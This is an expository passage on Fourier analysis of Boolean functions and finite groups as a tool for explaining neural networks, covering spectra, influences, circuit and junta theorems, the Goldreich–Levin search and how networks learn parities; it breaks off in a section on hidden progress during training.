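# Fourier analysis of Boolean functions and groups as a tool for explaining neural networks

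## Fourier expansions on bits and on groups

Fourier analysis of Boolean functions studies functions on strings of bits by writing each as a weighted sum of simple functions called parities, much as classical Fourier analysis writes a sound wave as a sum of pure tones. A corresponding theory covers functions on finite groups, such as the integers modulo a prime under addition, or the permutations of a few objects. Computer scientists have used these tools for decades in circuit complexity, cryptography, learning theory and the mathematics of voting.

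Some researchers now apply the same tools to artificial neural networks. A network is made of units, or neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A person can read every weight of a trained network and still have no idea how it arrives at its answers. Fourier analysis offers a fixed vocabulary for describing the function a network computes. It is harder to determine whether it also describes how the network computes that function.

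### Functions on bits

A Boolean function f assigns an output to each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs x, where x consists of n bits, each written as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1. The output can be a bit or any real number, so the theory covers a single neuron's activation as well as a yes-or-no answer. For a set S of bit positions, the parity χ_S(x) is the product of the bits of x at those positions. It equals +1 when an even number of those bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. The empty set gives the constant 1.

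Every function on n bits has exactly one expression as a weighted sum of parities, a theorem that O'Donnell (2014), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, takes as the starting point of the field:

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x)

The number f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of f on S, and the full list of coefficients is the spectrum of f.

Such a sum can be constructed explicitly. For each input a, the product of the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2, one per bit, equals 1 when x = a and 0 at every other input. Multiplying this product by f(a) and summing over all a gives f. Expanding the brackets leaves only products of distinct bits, which are the parities. The sum is unique because the 2ⁿ parities span the space of functions on 2ⁿ inputs, which has dimension 2ⁿ, so they are linearly independent.

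To find one coefficient, multiply f by the parity in question and average over all inputs:

f̂(S) = average of f(x) χ_S(x)

This works because the product of two different parities is a non-constant parity, which is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. Averaging therefore removes every term of the expansion except the one for S. When f takes only the values +1 and −1, the coefficient is the fraction of inputs on which f agrees with the parity minus the fraction on which they differ.

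The squared coefficients obey Parseval's identity:

average of f(x)² = Σ_S f̂(S)²

For a function with outputs ±1, the left side is 1, so the squared coefficients sum to 1. A spectrum is sparse when a few coefficients account for nearly all of that total. Those few terms then approximate the function well, because the mean-square error from dropping the other terms equals the sum of their squared coefficients. In *Walsh Analysis in the Twenty-First Century*, Episkoposian (2026) shows that, for ±1 functions, this sum also bounds the share of inputs where the shortened sum has the wrong sign, since the squared error at each such input is at least 1.

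All of these averages weight every input equally, but real data are rarely distributed uniformly. Under a non-uniform distribution, the parities are generally no longer orthogonal, and the formulas must be modified. The number of inputs also limits what can be computed in practice. A fast transform computes all the coefficients in about n·2ⁿ additions and subtractions, which is easy for three bits, but thirty bits already give more than a billion coefficients. Beyond that, one needs algorithms that search only for the large coefficients.

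### The majority of three bits

The majority function on three bits returns whichever value occurs more often. Its expansion is

Maj(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2

and since the order of the bits makes no difference, four cases are enough to check it.

| Bits equal to −1 | Inputs of this kind | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | x₁x₂x₃ | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
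| 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

The coefficient formula gives the same numbers. The first bit agrees with the majority on six of the eight inputs, so its coefficient is 6/8 − 2/8 = 1/2. The parity of all three bits agrees with the majority only on the two unanimous inputs, so its coefficient is 2/8 − 6/8 = −1/2. The constant and the three pairs have coefficient zero because flipping all three bits reverses the majority but doesn't change the constant or a pair's product, so the contributions from each input and its flipped version cancel. The four nonzero coefficients each have a square of 1/4, and these squares add up to 1, as Parseval's identity requires.

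The degree of a function is the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012) give this majority as an example. Its degree is 3 because the coefficient of the triple is non-zero, but the triple accounts for only a quarter of the squared weight, and the single bits account for the rest.

The influence of a bit is the probability, over a random input, that flipping it changes the output. In a majority vote of three, one voter decides the result only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so each influence is 1/2. The influence of a bit also equals the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of all sets containing it. For the first bit, the only such sets with nonzero coefficients are {1} and {1, 2, 3}, and their squared coefficients add up to 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

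This follows from taking half the difference between f with x₁ set to +1 and f with x₁ set to −1. Terms without x₁ cancel, and terms with x₁ lose that factor. For the majority this leaves (1 − x₂x₃)/2, which is 1 when the second and third bits disagree and 0 when they agree. The average of its square is the influence, which by Parseval's identity equals the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms containing x₁. For real-valued functions, where checking only whether the output changes is too crude, O'Donnell defines influence as this mean square.

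The three influences add up to the average sensitivity, 3/2, so called because it is also the average number of single-bit flips that change the result. No flip changes the result on the two unanimous inputs, and exactly two flips do on each of the other six, so the average is 12/8 = 3/2. The Fourier coefficients give the same total if each squared coefficient is multiplied by the number of bits in its set. The three single bits together contribute 3/4, and the triple contributes the other 3/4.

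Having few non-zero Fourier coefficients and having low degree are different kinds of simplicity. The parity of all n bits has only one non-zero coefficient, the fewest possible, but its degree is n. Its average sensitivity is also n, the maximum for a ±1-valued function, because flipping any bit always changes the output.

### Numbers modulo p

Parities turn addition into multiplication. If we go back to writing bits as 0 and 1 and add two bit strings position by position modulo 2, the parity of the sum, written as a sign, is the product of the two strings' parities. Functions with this property, χ(x + y) = χ(x)χ(y), are called characters, and they exist for other kinds of addition too.

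On the numbers 0 to p − 1, with addition that wraps around at p as on a clock face, there are p characters, one for each k from 0 to p − 1:

χ_k(x) = e^(2πikx/p) = cos(2πkx/p) + i sin(2πkx/p)

The integer k is the frequency. One can picture the p numbers evenly spaced around a circle, with character k moving k places round for every step of 1 in x. The coefficient of f at frequency k is the average of f(x) times the complex conjugate of χ_k(x), and Parseval's identity holds as before with absolute values squared. When f is real and p is odd, frequencies k and p − k are mirror images that combine into one cosine and one sine:

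f(x) = a₀ + Σ [a_k cos(2πkx/p) + b_k sin(2πkx/p)], with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2

A single cosine is as sparse as a non-constant real function can be here. The function that equals 1 at zero and 0 at every other number is at the other extreme. All p of its complex coefficients equal 1/p, so no small set of frequencies approximates it well.

Now set p = 2. The two characters are the constant 1 and (−1)^x, and the second is just the bit itself in ±1 form. For a function of several inputs, the building blocks are products of characters, one per input. With n inputs modulo 2 these products are exactly the parities, so the expansion on bits is the case of n copies of the integers modulo 2. With two inputs a and b modulo p, the blocks are products χ_j(a)χ_k(b), and any function that depends only on a + b uses only the blocks with j = k. (The algorithm that networks learn for modular addition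 rests on this fact.)

Degree ranks parities by the number of bits they involve, so a parity of one bit is simpler than a parity of seventeen. Addition modulo a prime p gives no similar ranking of the non-zero frequencies. Multiplying every input by a fixed non-zero number r relabels the numbers and preserves the addition table, but it turns frequency k into frequency rk. Frequency 1 is therefore no simpler than frequency 17 with respect to addition.

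### Permutations and other groups

A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into a third, an identity element, and an inverse that undoes each element. Bit strings and the numbers modulo p are groups in which order makes no difference. For permutations, order can matter. With three items in a row, swapping the first two and then the last two gives a different arrangement from making the same swaps in the opposite order. A character with ordinary numbers as values cannot represent that difference, since ab = ba for numbers, but a function with matrices as values can.

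A representation assigns each group element g an invertible matrix π(g) so that π(gh) = π(g)π(h). It is irreducible when no change of coordinates splits all the matrices at once into smaller blocks. The simplest example beyond the constant 1 is the sign of a permutation. Any permutation can be produced by a sequence of swaps, and the sequences that produce a given permutation either all have an even number of swaps or all have an odd number. The sign is +1 if that number is even and −1 if it is odd. Signs multiply when permutations are combined, so the sign is a 1 × 1 representation, closely related to the parity on bits. The six permutations of three items have three irreducible representations, up to a change of coordinates: the constant, the sign, and a set of 2 × 2 matrices that rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle with the items at its corners.

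Irreducible representations take over the role of frequencies. Episkoposian gives the expansion as

f(g) = Σ_π d_π Tr( f̂(π) π(g)* )

Here d_π is the size of the matrices π(g), Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and the star means the conjugate transpose. The coefficient f̂(π) is the average of f(g)π(g) over the group, so it is a matrix. Parseval's identity now has a factor d_π in front of each squared coefficient, where the square of a matrix means the sum of the squared magnitudes of its entries. When the order of multiplication makes no difference, every irreducible representation is 1 × 1 and the formula reduces to the expansion in characters.

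A group can also be divided into cosets. A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group, and multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element gives a coset. If the fixed element always goes on the same side, the cosets divide the group into pieces of equal size that don't overlap. For example, the three even permutations of three items form a subgroup. Multiplying them by any swap gives the other coset, the three odd permutations. The sign is +1 on the first coset and −1 on the second, so computing the sign representation of a permutation g is equivalent to determining which of the two cosets contains g.

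The coset and Fourier descriptions of a function do not always match. For example, the function equal to 1 on the two permutations that leave item 1 in place and 0 on the other four picks out a single coset, but its Fourier expansion has more than one part. Its mean square of 1/3 splits into 1/9 on the constant, 0 on the sign and 2/9 on the triangle matrices. Cosets are no help modulo a prime, because the only subgroups are zero by itself and the whole group.

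### From a function to a mechanism

Everything above concerns functions, which are tables of inputs and outputs. A mechanism is the series of intermediate steps by which a network, or any other device, produces those outputs. Explaining a mechanism means naming those steps and showing where in the network each one takes place.

Many mechanisms can compute the same function, as the three-bit majority shows. One adds the three bits and takes the sign of the total. A second, which O'Donnell uses to illustrate decision trees, reads the first two bits, returns their common value if they match, and otherwise reads and returns the third. A third evaluates the Fourier expansion by subtracting the product of the three bits from their sum and halving the result. The three mechanisms compute different intermediate values, but they agree on all eight inputs and so have the same Fourier spectrum, degree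 and influences.

The adding device is a single artificial neuron with three equal weights. It never multiplies the three bits, but the x₁x₂x₃ term still accounts for a quarter of the sum of its output's squared Fourier coefficients. This term comes from the jump in the sign function. A non-zero coefficient alone is therefore not evidence that some part of a network computes the corresponding parity.

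Researchers try to tell mechanisms apart by ablation, in which they remove or overwrite part of a network and see whether its behaviour changes. The conclusion depends on how they measure behaviour. In the third device, replacing the product of the bits with zero leaves (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2. This changes the output value on every input but keeps the sign correct on all eight, so an experimenter who measured only accuracy would conclude that the product did nothing.

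Several explanations can fit the evidence from a single fixed network, even with complete access to it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define a mechanistic explanation as an algorithm together with a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the exclusive-or of two bits. This function is a parity, so it has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation of the kinds they allowed.

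They first looked for sub-networks that compute exclusive-or on their own, and then for logic gates whose values match the neurons inside. Many sub-networks computed it perfectly, and each had several interpretations that fit. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested these groups by swapping in values from a different input and checking that the network's output changed in the same way as the algorithm's. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at more than one location in the network.

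The network is tiny and the result applies to particular tests, so stricter criteria might rule out some of the mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues also leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique, since it may be enough for it to predict the network's behaviour and let people control it. Still, exclusive-or has the shortest possible spectrum, and this did not help identify a single mechanism.

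### Grokking, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Grokking, which often comes up alongside Fourier analysis in research on neural networks, is generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. Suppose a network is trained on part of the addition table modulo p. It may soon get every training example right while doing little better than chance on the rest of the table, and then, after many more passes over the training data, learn to answer the rest correctly too. Accuracy on the training examples is perfect both before and after this change, so it can't show what changed. But the function the network computes on the full table is different, and so is that function's Fourier spectrum.

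A network stores each feature, meaning some property of the input, as a direction in the space of activations. Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons by letting these directions overlap. Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions, but three features can share the plane at angles of 120 degrees. If one feature is active with strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a neuron that replaces negative values with zero turns these into 1, 0 and 0. If two features are active at once, both with strength 1, the measurement for each is only 1/2. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together. It also means that one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so single neurons are a poor place to look for the steps of a mechanism.

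A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that researchers train to undo superposition. Its encoder turns an activation vector v into a longer list of non-negative numbers z, in a common design by z = max(0, Wv + b). Its decoder rebuilds the vector as v′ = Dz + c, a weighted sum of the columns of D plus a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many columns:

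‖v − v′‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The constant λ sets how heavily each active entry is penalized. The columns of D are the dictionary atoms, and ideally each one corresponds to a single feature. "Sparse" means something different here than it does for a spectrum. A sparse autoencoder uses few atoms on any one input, though it may use thousands over a whole data set. A sparse Fourier expansion has few terms in total, and on bits every term is +1 or −1 on every input, so none is ever zero.

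### What a spectrum leaves open

Unlike a learned dictionary, a Fourier expansion uses parities fixed in advance and has unique coefficients. But those coefficients depend only on the function a network computes, so two networks with the same table of outputs have the same spectrum, however differently they work inside. Episkoposian makes a similar point about signal processing and cryptography, where an orthogonal transform "supplies a representation" and any further conclusion needs further assumptions about the task.

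Each neuron's activation in a neural network is also a function of the input, so one can first check whether its Fourier spectrum is sparse too. One can then check whether the weights between layers combine the Fourier components as a proposed algorithm requires, and whether overwriting a component changes the output as that algorithm predicts. A sparse spectrum at the output implies none of these. The question is which of them, in which networks, is enough to explain how the network computes the function rather than only describe the function.

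## Theorems on which functions have short spectra and how to find them

Most Boolean functions have no short spectrum. If each of the 2ⁿ outputs is set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip, every squared coefficient averages 1/2ⁿ, and the weight spreads over all of them. With 20 bits there are about a million coefficients, each roughly a thousandth in size, and no small subset approximates the function. Several theorems show that particular kinds of functions do have short spectra, usually by assuming some limit on the function, such as that a small circuit computes it.

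### Shallow circuits

Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1989. It applies to circuits of AND and OR gates in d layers, where each gate may take any number of inputs and the bottom layer reads the input bits and their negations. Let s be the number of gates below the output. In the form that O'Donnell gives, for any ε up to 1/2, the squared coefficients on all sets larger than

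(C log(s/ε))^(d−1) · log(1/ε)

add up to at most ε, where C is a constant. If d is fixed and s grows only as a power of n, this threshold grows as a power of log n, so nearly all the weight sits on sets much smaller than n.

The proof fixes most of the input bits at random and leaves a small fraction free. A wide AND gate almost certainly receives a false input and becomes constant, as does a wide OR gate that receives a true one. Håstad's switching lemma makes this precise for two layers at a time. After enough rounds, the whole circuit has very probably shrunk to a decision tree that reads only a few of the free bits, and a tree of depth k has no nonzero Fourier coefficients on sets of more than k bits. When some bits of a large parity are fixed, it becomes a parity of its remaining free bits, up to sign. So if the original function had much weight on large sets, the shrunken function would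 usually still have weight on fairly large sets, which is impossible for a shallow tree.

A circuit of this kind therefore needs exponentially many gates to compute the parity of all n bits, or even to agree with it on noticeably more than half of the inputs.

The theorem does not carry over to shallow neural networks, because a neuron can do more than an AND or OR gate. A single sign neuron can compute the majority of n bits, while an AND/OR circuit of fixed depth needs exponential size to do so. One hidden layer of n neurons is enough to compute parity. Let neuron j output 1 when at least j of the input bits are −1, and 0 otherwise. The sum 1 − 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 2h₃ + … then flips between +1 and −1 each time the number of −1s goes up by one, so it equals the parity.

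### Functions that depend on few bits

Low degree strongly restricts a function with outputs ±1. Such a function of degree k depends on at most k·2^(k−1) of its n input bits, however large n is. The limit is four bits for degree 2 and twelve for degree 3.

The proof uses half the difference between f with one bit set to +1 and f with that bit set to −1. This is a polynomial of degree at most k − 1, so it is either zero everywhere or non-zero on at least a 1/2^(k−1) share of the inputs. That share is the bit's influence, so each bit that f depends on has influence at least 1/2^(k−1). The influences add up to at most k, since their sum equals the sum of the squared coefficients weighted by set size, so f depends on at most k·2^(k−1) bits.

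A Boolean function of degree 1 depends on at most one bit. Friedgut, Kalai and Naor proved that this is still approximately true when the function is close to degree 1. If sets of two or more bits carry at most ε of the squared weight, the function agrees with a constant, a single bit or a negated bit on all but an O(ε) fraction of inputs. Majority on many bits doesn't contradict this, because only about 64% of its squared weight is on single bits, and the other 36% is too much for the theorem to apply.

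Friedgut's junta theorem uses average sensitivity instead of degree to show that a function is close to a junta, a function that depends on only a few of its input bits. If f has average sensitivity k, then for any ε some function of at most 2^(Ck/ε) bits, where C is a constant, agrees with f on all but an ε share of inputs. The bound is powerful in theory because it doesn't depend on n, but it grows exponentially in k/ε. Even if C were 1, an average sensitivity of 5 and an error of 10% would allow 2⁵⁰ bits, about 10¹⁵, which is far more than the number of input bits in any network one would want to analyse this way.

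If f has variance v, its influences add up to at least v, so some bit has influence at least v/n. Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved the stronger result that some bit always has influence at least c·v·(log n)/n for a constant c. A voting rule shows that this bound can't be improved in general by more than a constant factor. The voters are split into groups of roughly log n people, and a motion passes when at least one group votes for it unanimously. With suitable group sizes, the result is close to a fair coin flip and every voter's influence is of order (log n)/n. Having one bit with this much influence is a much weaker property than having a short spectrum, but it does mean that a search for important inputs has at least one to find.

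These results need outputs of ±1. The average of n bits has degree 1 and depends on all of them, so the limits on the number of bits may not hold for a neuron with a real-valued activation. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, November 2026) partly covers the real-valued case. It proves that every function of degree d with values between 0 and 1 has a bit whose influence is at least some fixed polynomial in the ratio of the variance to d. The bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs, and the average of n bits satisfies it because its variance shrinks as n grows.

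David Turturean found the proof with a research system at the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI). The system ran a non-public Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) comes with a complete formalisation in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The conjecture came from quantum computing. According to Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), its main consequence is to rule out very large quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about random bits.

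### Single neurons

A linear threshold function, or sign neuron, outputs the sign of ℓ(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − θ. Its Chow parameters are its constant and n single-bit Fourier coefficients. These n + 1 of its 2ⁿ coefficients are enough to identify it among all functions with outputs ±1.

To see why, let f be the sign of ℓ, with θ shifted slightly if necessary so that ℓ is never zero, and let g be any ±1 function with the same Chow parameters. By Plancherel's identity, the average of a product of two functions equals the sum of the products of their coefficients. Since ℓ has degree 1, only the constant and single-bit coefficients contribute to the averages of f·ℓ and g·ℓ, and f and g share those coefficients, so the two averages are equal. But f·ℓ equals |ℓ| at every input, while g·ℓ equals |ℓ| where g agrees with f and −|ℓ| where it does not. A single disagreement would make the average of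 g·ℓ smaller, so g must equal f at every input.

The Chow parameters identify the function but not the weights. Weights (1, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 4) both give the majority of three bits when θ is zero.

Raviv, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Robustness of Neural Networks through Fourier Stabilization*, used Chow parameters to make malware-detecting networks harder to fool with small changes to the input. They chose new weights for individual neurons to maximise the average distance between an input and the neuron's decision boundary. When distance means the total change to the input bits, the best new weights are the signs of the single-bit coefficients, which match the signs of the old weights. Replacing the weights can change what a neuron computes. For example, a neuron with weights (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) and no threshold follows the first bit unless all four others oppose it. With the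 new weights it computes the majority of the five bits, which gives a different answer on a quarter of all inputs. They therefore replaced the weights of only selected neurons, and in their experiments the networks became considerably harder to evade. Their derivation assumes uniformly random inputs, and they defend this assumption by the method's results on real data sets.

Knowing n + 1 coefficients doesn't tell us how many terms a neuron's expansion needs. One measure of this is the entropy of the spectrum, which treats the squared coefficients as probabilities:

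H(f) = Σ_S f̂(S)² log₂(1/f̂(S)²)

If M coefficients share the weight equally, the entropy H is log₂ M. The majority of three bits has four equal squared coefficients, so its entropy is 2. Paraashar and Saurabh (2026) explain in *Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations* that, in general, the coefficients with squares below 2^(−H/ε) together hold at most ε of the weight. By Parseval's identity, there are at most 2^(H/ε) other coefficients.

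Friedgut and Kalai conjectured in 1996 that entropy never exceeds a constant times average sensitivity. In *Fourier entropy of threshold functions and their compositions*, Shmalo (2026) proved this for every linear threshold function, with a constant below 8.937. Shmalo also proved a bound for any ±1 function of m threshold functions, with the constant replaced by 11.238 + 3.4 log₂ m. This bound applies to every network with one hidden layer of m sign neurons and a yes-or-no output, whatever its weights.

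The guarantee can still be trivial for a typical neuron. The majority function on 101 bits has average sensitivity of about 8, so Shmalo's bound on its entropy is about 72. With ε = 0.1, the guarantee allows up to 2⁷²⁰ coefficients, but only 2¹⁰¹ exist. The bound is informative when the average sensitivity is very small compared with the number of inputs.

According to Paraashar and Saurabh, the conjecture is still open for general functions, and so is a related one by Mansour. Mansour conjectured that, for any fixed error, a number of coefficients polynomial in t is enough to approximate an OR of t ANDs.

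### Searching for the large coefficients

Even when a function has a short spectrum, its large coefficients have to be found among 2ⁿ candidates. If the weight lies on sets of at most k bits, one can estimate the coefficient of every such set from random examples. This is slow for large inputs, since 1,000 bits and k = 3 already give about 167 million sets. It also misses any large coefficient on a set of more than k bits.

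Goldreich and Levin devised a better search for use in cryptography. It finds every coefficient of size at least τ, on sets of any size, provided that we can query f at any input. The search measures the combined weight of many coefficients at once by grouping their sets into buckets. A bucket consists of all sets that contain the same members of the first k bit positions, for example all sets that include position 1 but not position 2.

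1. Start with one bucket that holds all 2ⁿ sets.
2. Split a bucket in two, according to whether a set includes the next position.
3. Estimate the sum of squared coefficients in each half.
4. Discard a half if its estimate is at most τ²/2.
5. Repeat until every remaining bucket holds a single set.

Step 3 is possible because the weight of a bucket is an average over pairs of inputs. Let S be the positions that the bucket has included so far among the first k. Draw the last n − k bits once and call them z. Draw the first k bits twice, independently, and call the results y and y′. Then

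weight of the bucket = average of f(y, z) χ_S(y) · f(y′, z) χ_S(y′)

For a fixed z, averaging f(y, z)χ_S(y) over y gives the coefficient on S of f as a function of y alone. This coefficient is itself a function of z, and its Fourier coefficients are the coefficients of f in the bucket. By Parseval's identity, its average square is therefore the bucket's weight. Estimating that square requires two independent draws of y, because the product of two independent estimates averages to the square of the true value, while the square of a single estimate does not.

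Parseval's identity also keeps the list of buckets short. Buckets at the same stage don't overlap, so their weights add up to at most 1. If each estimate is accurate to within τ²/4, every bucket the algorithm keeps has a true weight of at least τ²/4, so it keeps at most 4/τ² buckets at any stage. It never discards a set with a coefficient of size τ or more, since that coefficient alone gives the set's bucket a weight of at least τ². Coefficients between τ/2 and τ may or may not appear in the final list, and smaller ones never do.

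With 1,000 bits and τ = 0.1, at most 400 buckets are active at once and the search needs at most 800,000 estimates, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients. A standard sampling bound requires about five million pairs of inputs per estimate to reach the required accuracy, so the worst case is around four trillion pairs. Functions with only a few large coefficients have far fewer active buckets and need far fewer pairs.

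One of O'Donnell's examples, a function of four bits, is small enough to work through by hand. It equals +1 when the last two bits are both −1, when the four bits never increase from left to right, or when they never decrease, and −1 otherwise. Its coefficient on {3, 4} is 5/8, those on {1, 2} and {2, 3} are both 3/8, the one on {1, 4} is −3/8, and the other twelve have magnitude 1/8. If τ = 1/2 and the estimates are exact, the search discards buckets with a weight of 8/64 or less. The table labels each bucket by the positions included so far.

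| Positions decided | Buckets kept, with weights in 64ths | Buckets discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅: 40; {1}: 24 | none |
| 1 and 2 | ∅: 28; {1}: 12; {2}: 12; {1, 2}: 12 | none |
| 1 to 3 | {3}: 26; {1}: 10; {2, 3}: 10; {1, 2}: 10 | ∅, {2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}: 2 each |
| 1 to 4 | {3, 4}: 25; {1, 4}: 9; {2, 3}: 9; {1, 2}: 9 | {1}, {3}, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 4}: 1 each |

In the first entry, for example, y and y′ are two draws of the first bit, and the other three bits stay the same. Half the time the draws match, and the product of the outputs is +1. When they differ, the product is −1 for the three of the eight settings of the other bits where the first bit matters, and +1 for the other five. The average is 1/2 + 1/2 · (5/8 − 3/8) = 5/8, or 40/64.

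The four remaining coefficients hold 52/64 of the weight. Three of them have size 3/8, which is below τ, but the search kept them because each one's weight of 9/64 was just high enough. The sign of the four-term sum matches the function on 15 of the 16 inputs. The search isn't worthwhile on so few bits, because it computes the weights of 22 buckets when there are only 16 coefficients to compute directly.

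Kushilevitz and Mansour turned the Goldreich–Levin search into a method for learning an unknown function. The method collects large coefficients until little weight is left, estimates each one by averaging, and predicts with the sign of the resulting sum. If M coefficients carry nearly all the weight, the running time is polynomial in M, n and one over the permitted error. The method finds a parity of 50 bits as easily as a single bit, whereas long parities are hard to learn by gradient descent on examples. Researchers have since adapted the search to the activations of trained networks.

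### How brevity depends on the basis

Every function on bits is a unique weighted sum of ANDs, called its Möbius expansion, just as it is a unique weighted sum of parities. We write each bit as b = 0 or 1, with x = 1 − 2b, so that b = 1 corresponds to x = −1. The AND of several bits is then the product of their b's, since the product equals 1 only when every b does.

Converting between the two expansions just means multiplying out brackets. The parity of k bits is the product of the factors (1 − 2bᵢ), which expands into 2ᵏ Möbius terms, and the term for a set of j bits has coefficient (−2)ʲ. The AND of k bits is the product of the factors (1 − xᵢ)/2, which expands into 2ᵏ Fourier terms, each of size 2⁻ᵏ. For k = 10 the contrast looks like this:

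| Function of ten bits | Fourier expansion | Möbius expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 term, coefficient 1 | 1,024 terms, with sizes from 1 to 1,024 |
| AND, with output 0 or 1 | 1,024 terms, each of size 1/1,024 | 1 term, coefficient 1 |

A very simple function can have many Fourier terms. The AND of 10 inputs has 1,024, all equal in size, so capturing 90% of its squared weight takes 922 of them.

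Changing the output to ±1 makes the spectrum sparse by the usual definition but doesn't solve the problem. The function 1 − 2·AND has a constant coefficient of 1,022/1,024, which accounts for 99.6% of the squared weight. The constant 1 therefore approximates the function correctly on all but one of the 1,024 inputs. But that input is the only one on which the AND is true, so it is the one that would matter for a neuron that detects a rare combination of features.

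The products of 0/1 variables in the Möbius expansion are not orthogonal, so Parseval's identity fails, and the size of a coefficient doesn't show how much error results from dropping it. The Goldreich–Levin search relies on Parseval's identity at every step and has no direct counterpart for this expansion.

### Assumptions that a trained network may not meet

The search requires freely chosen inputs, because it compares pairs that agree on all the remaining bits. A fixed data set rarely contains such pairs. With 100 random bits, two examples agree on the last 90 with probability 2⁻⁹⁰. A network that takes bits as input can be run on any string. But a neuron deep inside a language model takes the activations of earlier layers as input, and many combinations of those may never occur on real text.

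Averaging uniformly over all inputs causes a related difficulty. Suppose bits 1 and 2 are always equal in the training data. The parities x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ are then equal on every training example, but the uniform spectrum gives them separate coefficients. Each coefficient is an average over all inputs, and bits 1 and 2 differ in half of them. The coefficients therefore partly reflect how the network behaves on kinds of inputs it was never trained on.

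The theorems also take the coordinates as given, although the length of a function's spectrum depends on them. A wave with a single frequency on the numbers modulo 113 is one term in the Fourier expansion for that group. If each number is written with seven binary digits instead, the same wave becomes a product of seven factors, one per digit, each with two non-zero terms. It then has 128 non-zero parity coefficients, and for frequency 1 the largest carries only 44% of the weight, so someone who had only the binary digits could easily miss the wave.

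These results concern the function, not the device that computes it. The theorem of Linial, Mansour and Nisan comes closest to connecting the two, since it derives a property of the spectrum from the size and depth of a circuit. It can rule out a mechanism, because a function with a lot of weight on large sets cannot be computed by a small, shallow AND/OR circuit. But a short spectrum does not imply that such a circuit exists. Parity has a single Fourier term, and majority has nearly all its weight on sets of bounded size for any fixed error, yet small, shallow AND/OR circuits can compute neither.

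## Theory and tests of which Boolean functions networks learn

A large enough network can compute any Boolean function, including the great majority that have no short spectrum, but training may reach only some of them. If training reliably produced functions of low degree or low average sensitivity, an analyst could look for large coefficients among the small sets and ignore the rest. With 40 input bits, that would leave a manageable 102,091 sets of at most four bits to check, out of about a trillion.

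### What the first gradient contains

Suppose the correct output is the parity of k unknown bits out of n. If a guess about which bits matter is wrong by even one bit, its parity matches the correct output on exactly half of all inputs, so the learner can't tell that the guess is partly right. Methods that learn from noisy averages over the data, such as gradient descent, therefore need a number of steps that grows like n raised to a multiple of k.

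Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, showed that the very first gradient can still reveal the relevant bits. Take a single neuron with output max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) and start every weight at 1. Let the loss be −y times the output, where y = χ_S(x) is the correct label. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the average loss, one per weight:

gradient for wᵢ = −average of χ_S(x) · xᵢ · 1[x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ 0]

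The last factor is 1 when the sum is non-negative and 0 otherwise. For odd n it equals (1 + Maj(x))/2. Since xᵢ² = 1, the product χ_S(x)xᵢ is the parity of S with i removed if i is in S, and with i added if it is not. Each entry of the gradient is therefore minus half of a Fourier coefficient of the majority function, for a set of size k − 1 if the bit is relevant and k + 1 if it is irrelevant.

Larger sets have smaller coefficients here. By the exact formula for majority's spectrum, when k is even, the coefficient at size k + 1 is (k − 1)/(n − k) times as large as the one at size k − 1, ignoring signs. With five bits and k = 2, majority's coefficient is 3/8 on each bit and −1/8 on each triple. One step of gradient descent raises the two relevant weights by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers the other three by 1/16. A single neuron of this type can't compute the parity, but its weights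 now show which bits matter.

Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. It shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as n^(k−1). With 51 bits, the relevant entries have size 0.056 for a parity of two bits and 0.0011 for a parity of four. Distinguishing them from sampling noise takes a few thousand examples for two bits and a few million for four. For odd k the gap vanishes, because the Fourier expansion of majority has no terms of even size. A neuron with a non-zero threshold can have such terms, and networks do learn parities of three bits in practice.

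Barak and colleagues used this gap to prove that a whole two-layer network learns the parity when k is even and n is odd and sufficiently large. The proof requires specially chosen starting weights of ±1 and batches of at least about nᵏ examples, large enough for one step to reveal the relevant bits. Their experiments succeeded under much looser conditions, including ordinary random starting weights and batches of a single example.

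### Progress that the loss does not show

Those experiments tested 15 network configurations on parities of two, three and four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. Every combination had a learning rate at which at least a fifth of the 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. With almost every architecture, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell abruptly.

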